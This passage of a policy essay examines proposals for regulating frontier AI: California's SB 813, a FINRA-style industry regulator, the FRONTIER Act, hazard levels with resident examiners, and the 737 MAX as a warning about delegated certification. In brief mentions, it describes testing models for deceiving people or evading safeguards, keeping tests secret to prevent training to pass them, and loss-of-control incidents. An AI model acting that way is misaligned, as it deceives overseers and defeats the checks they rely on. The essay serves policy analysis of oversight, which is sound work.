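Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* had approved of the voluntary design of an earlier version, but similarly warned legislators against creating expectations too early about what rules should exist and who should certify companies.

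Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom moved the deadline for the law's criteria forward by eight months, to 1 May 2027. His order, *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), also asked for advice on requiring large developers to accept verification organisations inside their laboratories. The resulting report came out on 18 November. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

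Hadfield was one of the report's four outside advisers, and its recommendations are closer to her plan with Clark than to Ball's, because they would make checks compulsory and have the state set the standard. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

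Compulsory checks would create demand for verification organisations without taking away victims' right to sue. Legislators would still have to decide who chooses the organisation, a choice SB 813 leaves to the developer.

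## The proposed industry-funded regulator modelled on FINRA

Developers that choose their own certifier have a reason to pick a lenient one. A self-regulatory organisation removes that choice, because one private body covers the whole industry and every firm pays for it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The Trump administration drafted an order to create a similar body, but it had stalled by late August.

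### How FINRA works

The arrangement goes back to 1938, when the SEC was four years old and had too few staff to supervise thousands of small securities dealers. Congress let the dealers form an association, which became NASD, to police them under the SEC's supervision. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's part in self-regulation to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. According to FINRA, it was formed on 30 July 2007, when NASD and the New York Stock Exchange combined their supervision of brokers.

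FINRA is a private non-profit company, but the law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. Members fund it through fees. FINRA keeps fines separate from its operating budget (FINRA, 2026), so staff salaries do not depend on them.

FINRA writes detailed rules for brokers and files each one with the SEC, which can approve it, reject it or later rewrite it. The SEC therefore has more control than the European Commission, which can only accept or refuse a harmonised standard. In one case, FINRA asked on 29 December 2025 to replace its rules on how much day traders may borrow. The SEC approved the change on 14 April 2026, according to its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). The review took three and a half months, not counting FINRA's drafting time.

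Routine rule changes can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them afterwards. Of the ten entries dated 15 October to 23 November 2026 on the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page, six took effect this way. The SEC opened proceedings to decide whether to reject another change, which concerned how parties to a dispute choose arbitrators.

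FINRA's staff inspect brokers and bring cases before its own hearing panels, which can fine a firm or expel it. A broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. Members must hand over records and testify when FINRA asks. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but it can bar anyone from the industry for refusing, which is usually as effective.

### What Hassabis proposed

The new body would be a partnership between government and industry, or a self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision. Hassabis wants its board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. He told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*) that independent members should form the majority and might include winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Industry would provide most of the money, because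 the body would have to compete for scarce experts and pay for large amounts of computing.

The regulator would define frontier models by their capabilities. It would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and cover any model that scored above certain thresholds, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. Other models would be exempt. This avoids a flaw in the state laws, whose threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some of the most capable models.

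Hassabis would also raise the threshold for frontier models as AI improves, which could exempt dangerous models from testing. Suppose a model needs a score of 60 to count as frontier in 2026 and 80 in 2028. A new model that scored 70 would be tested in 2026 but not in 2028, although it could help an attacker just as much. Open-weight models would be the most likely to avoid testing this way, because they tend to reach a given level some months after closed ones, and nobody can recall them once they are released. Hassabis told Axios that open models could pose grave biological and nuclear threats within 18 months. The body would therefore need a fixed threshold for danger as well as a moving one for the frontier.

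At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release, the same limit as in Executive Order 14409. The body would test models' skill in cyberattacks and biology, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on matters of national security. It would also look for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep the questions secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. It would replace outdated tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. It would also encourage good practices, such as publishing technical details of each model and vetting key staff, and work with developers to fix serious flaws that emerged after release.

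Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. In a serious situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Compulsory tests with a pass mark set outside the company would be a large change, because the EU's Code, the state laws and Executive Order 14409 all let the developer decide when to hold a model back.

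### From praise to a stalled order

Several of Hassabis's rivals welcomed the idea within a week, as Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything like a licence for AI, preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block unsafe models.

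The timing helps explain developers' enthusiasm. The June export ban on Anthropic's best models had just ended, and OpenAI had then agreed to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A company in that position may want a regulator simply because it would be more predictable than such restrictions. Developers' support is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a strict regulator.

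Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a White House version. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, described an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not decided how to fund the body, what it would test or what the SEC would do.

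Bessent's version would let financial firms as well as technology companies help set the standards, which might improve them. Banks are likely victims of AI cyberattacks, so they have a reason to want honest tests, much as fire insurers did when they backed Underwriters Laboratories. They have less at stake in tests of whether AI could help someone make biological weapons.

A draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation circulated inside the administration that summer, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September Trump signed the voluntary commitment with six companies instead. Hassabis had hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, but by early December there was no public sign that anyone had revived the order.

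The order could probably have launched only the voluntary stage. A president can invite companies to fund a testing body, but requiring them to join, pay and keep models that fail its tests off the market would almost certainly take an act of Congress. The SEC's existing powers over self-regulators cover securities, not AI models.

### Who pays and who sits on the board

Nine days after Hassabis published his plan, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy set out five design problems in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had been NIST's chief AI adviser. All three think that a body modelled on FINRA could work, but that its success will depend on early choices about independence, secrecy, legitimacy, access and measurement.

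On independence, they compare industry funding with the system in which bond issuers pay credit-rating agencies. The comparison is only partly fair. A bank could take its bonds to a different agency, but a developer would have only one regulator and, in the compulsory stage, could not refuse to pay. However, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while there are perhaps five frontier developers. If those five paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the budget and could withdraw it while membership was voluntary.

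Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would split the work into three parts, each with its own organisation and funding. One organisation would write the specifications, which define "safe" and "tested", and would accept no money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Evaluation would be the third part.

Splitting the funding is affordable because writing specifications costs much less than testing. A staff of 30 would cost about $10.5 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate for technical employees. Computing is the expensive part, and companies can pay for it without choosing the test questions or the pass mark. The main weakness is the difficulty of finding neutral money for the specifications. Congress could provide it, but it has underfunded CAISI. Charities could also provide it, as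 long as their wealth did not come from AI shares.

American financial regulators have not settled how to divide this kind of work between government and industry either. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a system that records trading on US securities markets, from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Congress, rather than the industry, would then fund the system, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, by contrast, would leave the infrastructure to companies.

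Industry can influence a regulator through its board as well as its funding. FINRA's board has 12 seats for public members, 10 for industry and one for its chief executive, according to FINRA. Member firms elect seven of the industry members, and the board appoints the public ones, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that even when public members hold a majority, they can drift towards the industry's priorities as their own interests change.

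FINRA now wants to end the public majority on its board. The SEC's list of filings confirms that FINRA has applied to amend its by-laws and that the SEC published the proposal on 10 November 2026, with comments due by 4 December. The entry does not describe the new board. According to *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), from the small news site Bureaucracy Times, industry members would outnumber public ones by one or two, on a board of 13 to 20 that includes the chief executive. Several committees could also have industry majorities, including the one that proposes candidates for the public seats, so brokers could gain influence over who represents the public.

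The present safeguards came out of a scandal. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares on Nasdaq, the market NASD then owned. Avoiding those prices kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to enforce its rules and that dealers had too much influence over it. It required NASD to add substantial public and non-industry representation.

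FINRA argues that the old conflict disappeared when NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006. It also points out that professional staff, not board members, decide whom to prosecute, and that the audit committee would keep its public majority. Industry members may well understand new products better. But brokers would still be supervising a body that punishes brokers, which was a conflict even apart from NASD's ownership of a market. The SEC has yet to rule on the proposal. For an AI regulator, the proposal is a reason to put the public majority in the statute, so that changing it would take a vote in Congress rather than one agency's consent.

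### FINRA's enforcement record

Critics say FINRA is too lenient with large firms. Kahn cites Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has repeatedly said that FINRA favours brokerages over investors, and Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are too low. Bennett says some large firms find it cheaper to pay a fine of several million dollars now and then than to comply.

FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted" but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG earns its living by advising on securities disputes with brokers and used only public information, so some of the 13 may have had good reasons not to be labelled. But FINRA had asked for this power, and its failure to use it at all that year is still hard to defend.

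FINRA can act forcefully. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million for misleading customers and for system failures, and ordered it to pay about $13 million in compensation. The fine was close to 6% of Robinhood's revenue for the previous year, twice the share that the EU's AI Act allows for general-purpose models. But FINRA has also failed to stop a large fraud. A committee of its board found in 2009 that staff had received repeated warnings about Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme. Government regulators have made similar mistakes, and the SEC failed to stop Bernard Madoff's scheme despite detailed tips.

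The latest reforms have mostly answered complaints from the industry. Two outside experts, Paul Eckert and the former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes, made 23 recommendations on enforcement in a report dated 30 June 2026. The *FINRA Progress Report* by Ascent RegTech, which sells compliance software, describes the recommendations as a response to complaints about due process, delays and the burden on firms. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* expect firms to get more transparency and easier credit for cooperating. Fairer procedures are worthwhile and may make penalties easier to uphold, but they do not address Bennett's complaint.

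Fines would be even less effective for an AI regulator. A developer that expected to earn $500 million by releasing a model a month early would profit from breaking the rules unless the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeded that amount. If the regulator could keep the model off the market, the developer could not make that trade, so the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan matters more than any penalties he might have added.

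### From voluntary to compulsory

Yoshua Bengio, who led one of the working groups on the EU's Code, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory ones. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis expects the standards to become compulsory "quickly" once the tests work, but he does not give a date or say who would decide that they work. If the developers on the board had a say in that decision, they could delay compulsory rules for years by continuing to find faults in the tests, some of them real.

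Congress could set a date in advance for the tests to become compulsory, for example after 18 months, unless the supervising agency published a finding that they were unreliable. Developers would then have a reason to help improve the tests, because stalling would no longer postpone the requirement by default. The agency could still postpone the date if the science proved too weak, but it would have to explain why publicly.

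The voluntary stage also limits what the body can learn. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that evaluators now get access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and at the company's discretion. FINRA does not have this problem, because brokers cannot trade with the public unless they belong to it. The new body could hire more easily than CAISI because it would not be bound by government pay scales, but its staff still could not test a model that a company had not given them.

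Under the proposed slowdown, competing AI developers would risk breaking antitrust law by agreeing to hold back products, and an industry's self-regulator is not automatically exempt. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let a dealer sue the exchange for cutting off his telephone connections to its members, because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), it allowed the exchange to fix brokers' commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to oversee those rates. AI developers would face much less antitrust risk in slowing down together if a statute let a federal agency review the decision.

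### Uncertain tests, secret results and foreign allies

A compulsory test needs to be reliable enough to justify keeping a product off the market. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that AI tests are that reliable yet, because benchmarks quickly become too easy for models, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate describes a model only as it was on the day of the test.

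Suppose the body bars any model that can complete at least half of a large class of dangerous tasks, and a model completes 45 of the 100 it tests. The usual margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the true figure could be 55%, in which case the model should have failed. Testing 1,000 tasks would shrink the margin to about three points, but good tasks are expensive to write and take time to run. The body would need a rule for doubtful cases. Failing every model that might be over the limit would hold back some harmless ones, while passing them all would let through some dangerous ones. Engineers can calculate the margin of error, but the choice of rule depends on how much risk is acceptable.

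Quarterly updates would help keep tests current, and rules on reporting uncertainty would help prevent false precision. A model that gains new tools after release would still need a new assessment. Hassabis proposes that developers cooperate with the body on serious flaws discovered after release, but he does not describe regular retesting.

The test results could also be dangerous. Unlike FINRA's inspectors, who find bad bookkeeping and fraud, an AI tester might find a new way to break into a power station. A body with early access to every frontier model would attract foreign spies. The national laboratories already handle secret work, so leaving the most sensitive tests to them would reduce the risk. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy fear that too much secrecy would turn the body into an arm of the intelligence agencies without the agencies' protections. They also fear that too little testing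 would leave America to learn about a dangerous capability from an enemy.

Hassabis hopes the American body would become a starting point for international standards. Kahn compares this to many countries' reliance on the US Food and Drug Administration's judgment of medicines. Foreign developers would also have to pass the test if they wanted American customers, but not if they were building a model only for their own country's army. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies to hesitate before accepting an arbiter that American companies fund. They add that the public may not trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear, and leaves out jobs, privacy and inequality.

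Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, is more hopeful about allies. He suggests in a 2026 paper, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), that other nations might accept an independent system more readily than one run solely by the US government. Both views may be right, since a foreign government could prefer an independent body to the NSA but trust its own testers more than either. Passing an American test would not release a company from its duties under the EU's AI Act.

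### Public power in private hands

Frazier thinks the government's shortage of expertise and slow procedures make a serious case for delegating power to private experts. But he calls the case incomplete, because self-regulation has failed in similar ways before and faces constitutional barriers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and the president the power to carry them out, so courts limit how much of either power a private body can hold.

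The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936). Congress had let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of most of the miners agree on maximum working hours that bound every mine. The Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private parties whose interests might be opposed to those of the competitors they bound.

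Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices and gave a federal commission power to approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the law because the boards worked under the commission's authority. FINRA's rule-making rests on the same principle, that a private body may propose a rule if a public agency makes the actual decision.

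Lawsuits over horse racing have tested how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress gave a private authority the job of writing national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled this unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and could not substitute its own policy. Within weeks Congress gave the commission power to change the rules. An appeals court in Cincinnati then upheld the scheme. In 2024 the New Orleans court accepted the rule-making but objected to the authority's power to investigate and bring cases. A third appeals court, in St. Louis, sided with the authority.

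In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the decisions of all three appeals courts and told them to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided days earlier. That ruling allowed a private company to help administer a fund for telephone and internet services, because the company gave advice and the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. *Consumers' Research* therefore helps private bodies that advise, but the case did not involve a private body with the power to punish.

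FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, through a fast procedure under which the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in November 2024 that expelling the firm before SEC review was probably unconstitutional, since a firm that loses its business at once may not survive long enough to win its appeal. The ruling was preliminary and narrow. FINRA could continue its case against Alpine, but could not expel the firm until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision.

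The voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan should raise few of these problems, because a company that can refuse is under little public power. But if the test were compulsory and a private body could keep a model off the market by its own decision, the developer could argue that it was being treated as Alpine had been. Federal electricity law shows one way to avoid this problem. A private organisation, NERC, writes reliability standards for the power grid and can fine companies that break them, but a fine cannot take effect until at least 31 days after NERC has notified the federal energy regulator, which can review the fine. An AI statute could similarly keep a failed model off the market for a short fixed period while a federal agency decided whether to confirm the result.

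The agency would also need power to rewrite the body's rules, which could conflict with the quarterly updates. The SEC took longer than a quarter to approve FINRA's rule on day traders. If each new set of tests went through the same process, the next set would be due before the agency had approved the last. Congress could require full approval for the level of risk at which a model fails and let new test questions take effect on filing, as most of FINRA's recent changes did. The agency would then have to watch for new questions that made the test easier.

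A public majority on the board would help the regulator in court as well as in public debate. In 2016 the appeals court in Washington struck down a law that let Amtrak, the passenger railway, help write standards affecting the freight companies whose tracks it used. The judges objected to giving a self-interested company regulatory power over its competitors. A small AI developer could make the same objection to a board on which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic decided which of the developer's models needed testing.

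All these safeguards depend on the supervising agency knowing enough to overrule the experts. The SEC has supervised self-regulators for almost ninety years, but its staff are mainly lawyers, accountants and economists. If the agency approved every test because it could not judge any of them, the body might satisfy a court while the companies in practice decided how much risk the public should bear.

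## Proposals for federal standards set by government

A federal agency could also set the safety standard itself instead of approving a private body's standard. Lawmakers and developers proposed several versions of this in 2026, but none had become law by early December. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model but would leave much of the standard to developers and private verifiers.

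### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to the one before:

- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.
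- A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. It must register with the department, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year.
- A very large frontier developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

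A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier, so a laboratory that sells nothing stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up worth $32 billion that would not need a framework until its revenue reached $50 million.

Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. The definition of an incident is wider than California's because it includes loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody is hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified if the models involved had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The department could raise that threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the rules to capable models below it, which included most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

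The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and the developer can demand a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully breaks an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

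This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials gave that reason for another export ban like the one on Anthropic's models in June, the company could ask a court to strike it down.

### Who writes the auditors' standard

Under the bill, a large developer would be the main author of its own safety standards. As in Illinois, the auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework, using "generally accepted" methods that nobody has yet written for frontier AI. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The bill doesn't make clear whether those requirements could include a limit on risk. It refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that companies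 would still choose their own.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* points out that only very large developers need a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill calls safeguards acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Each verifier proposes a plan with its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary grants a licence only if every part of the plan is adequate.

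None of the three state laws has a test of this kind, and it could allow very dangerous models. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, less than the expected benefits, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would refuse a one-in-20 chance of such a disaster, especially if others collected most of the benefits. The developer also chooses its verifier, so it could look for one likely to judge the benefits generously. The under secretary could prevent some of this by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

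Under the bill, verifiers must report at least every six months, to the department and the client at the same time, so the client cannot withhold a bad report. A verifier loses its licence if the models it checked prove inadequate, unless it had identified the fault and the client ignored its advice. Victims cannot sue the verifier unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Dean Ball's plan would instead protect developers from some lawsuits.

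A very large developer that receives a bad report has 14 days to say what it will do. The bill sets fines for failing to reply or for refusing access, but none specifically for rejecting the verifier's advice. The department could write rules on when a developer must take corrective action. Without such rules, the department might know that a company's safeguards were inadequate but have no clear power to act until the danger was imminent.

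### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft was 269 pages long and also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. The bill keeps only the part on frontier models and changes much of it.

The draft centred on CAISI, the federal testing office. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says the draft would have made CAISI permanent, authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than normal government rates. CAISI would also have licensed the verifiers. The July bill gives licensing to the new under secretary and does not mention CAISI. It authorises no money, and the fees it lets the department charge developers cover only the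 cost of registration.

Fewer companies would face the harder test under the bill than under the draft, which required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue to have a licensed verifier judge both its compliance and the adequacy of its framework. The bill also drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers, who could have won their jobs back with double back pay. It is stricter about reporting incidents, since the draft allowed 15 days for most reports.

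The two texts also differ on preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The draft would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but only for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its "sweeping preemption" made it harmful on balance.

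The bill's preemption is narrower but has no end date. On catastrophic risk, states could not impose their own transparency, outside audit or incident reporting duties on developers. That would remove the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue. State attorneys general could also sue under the federal act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, defends the uniform standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

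The bill's timing is a serious flaw because state rules would lapse before federal ones replaced them. Preemption would begin when the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one with room for clients. If the bill became law in March 2027, California's framework rules would lapse that month, and the federal ones would start in March 2028. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

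The House sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and, as of September, no further action. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline from November, would give the government a much larger role, with federal agencies sorting models into hazard levels and deciding which safeguards each level needs. The standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

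The idea of a safety scale for AI comes from the handling of pathogens and nuclear material. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which staff handle inside sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply. An AI scale might require only ordinary security for a weak model, and training on an isolated network for one that could attack a power grid.

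Unlike a laboratory, which usually knows which virus it is handling, a developer may not discover what its model can do until months after release. Agencies would have to reassess models and might often have to move them to a higher level. Six months is also very little time, but agencies would not need a standards committee's consensus and could start from the thresholds developers already publish.

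Under one proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies with the most advanced models and have full access to facilities and models during development. No other proposal would let the government see a model so early. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. Before the Hugging Face attack, examiners at OpenAI might have noticed that the company's test environments were not secure.

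Examiners need the power to require changes as well as access. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. The hazard-level framework does not specify what an examiner could do if a developer refused to add a safeguard. Its liability section covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face lawsuits and penalties.

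| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Hazard-level framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides acceptable risk? | Licensed verifiers, under a general test in the law | Developers; for the largest, verifiers under a general test in the law | Federal agencies |
| Who supervises? | CAISI | A new under secretary of commerce | Several agencies |
| Who checks developers? | Licensed verifiers | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest | Resident federal examiners |
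| Can an official halt a model? | No specific power | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | Not specified |
| What happens to state laws? | Three-year override of laws on model development | Permanent override on transparency, audits and incidents | Not addressed |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. A similar rule for AI would reverse the usual US position, which is that a developer may release a model unless someone finds grounds to stop it.

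On 2 June, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which warns of cyberattacks, biological misuse and early signs that AI is speeding up its own development. It proposes a national framework that relies partly on private assessors. In a clause-by-clause examination also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology warns that the plan could displace state laws before the federal system was working, as the FRONTIER Act would. She adds that it depends on measurements that do not yet exist. Both problems would favour developers, who would escape state duties at once while federal officials were still working out how to test them.

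The two companies therefore differed most on who could block a model. Amodei wanted a public agency to have that power, while OpenAI put more weight on assessment and a single national set of rules. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* went further, calling for stronger public institutions that could evaluate models before release, and for security requirements covering developers and the companies that host their models.

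Microsoft has gone further than OpenAI on testing. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) says that the government should have to test the most advanced models before release and that governments should set the safety standards. Microsoft also wants a debate about banning the most dangerous capabilities. It sells other companies' models as well as its own, so it may gain from tests that reassure customers. Even so, these proposals make it harder to argue that the whole industry considers compulsory testing unworkable.

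### What happened with the 737 MAX

Unlike AI law, aviation law has a public figure for acceptable risk. Designers of an airliner must show that any failure likely to destroy it is "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure at that rate would happen about once in 333 years.

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf while they remain on the company's payroll. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in this system, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 staff.

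Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about Boeing's MCAS flight software to judge the company's work independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had greatly increased the software's control over the plane's tail in 2016 without submitting certification documents to the FAA that described the change. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

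The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived possible "undue pressure" in their work.

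The slow response in the simulator mattered because Boeing had classified the fault as less than catastrophic, partly on the assumption that pilots would react quickly. The lower classification brought lighter requirements. AI hazard levels could fail in the same way if developers classified their own models. Examiners would need the final say on classification, access to every relevant test result, and prompt notice when a developer changed a model after its assessment.

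Despite these findings, some evidence favors delegation. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and should keep using manufacturers' experts. The wider safety record gives that view some support, because no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Congress kept delegation in its reforms of December 2020, but required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and created penalties for managers who interfere with them.

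Even after the reforms, a panel blew off a new 737 MAX in flight in January 2024 because Boeing's workers had left out four bolts. Federal investigators blamed Boeing and criticised the FAA's oversight. The FAA limited production and put more inspectors in the factories, which is close to what the hazard-level framework recommends for AI.

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work for separate firms, so they would be more independent than Boeing's staff. But the 737 MAX suggests the government would still need its own engineers to question them. AI regulators would also lack the decades of accident data that help the FAA judge whether a one-in-a-billion estimate is believable.

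### Slow, short of experts and open to capture

Certifying a new type of aircraft typically takes five to nine years, while a leading AI developer may release several models in a single year. A regulator that examined each model as thoroughly would stop the industry. It could instead approve a developer's safety procedures and test only the models that were more capable than earlier ones. Agencies can also move quickly when they have staff and a clear priority. In 2020 the Food and Drug Administration authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine 21 days after the manufacturers applied. That review followed months of preparation and a large clinical trial, so an AI agency would also have to start work before a developer was ready to release its model.

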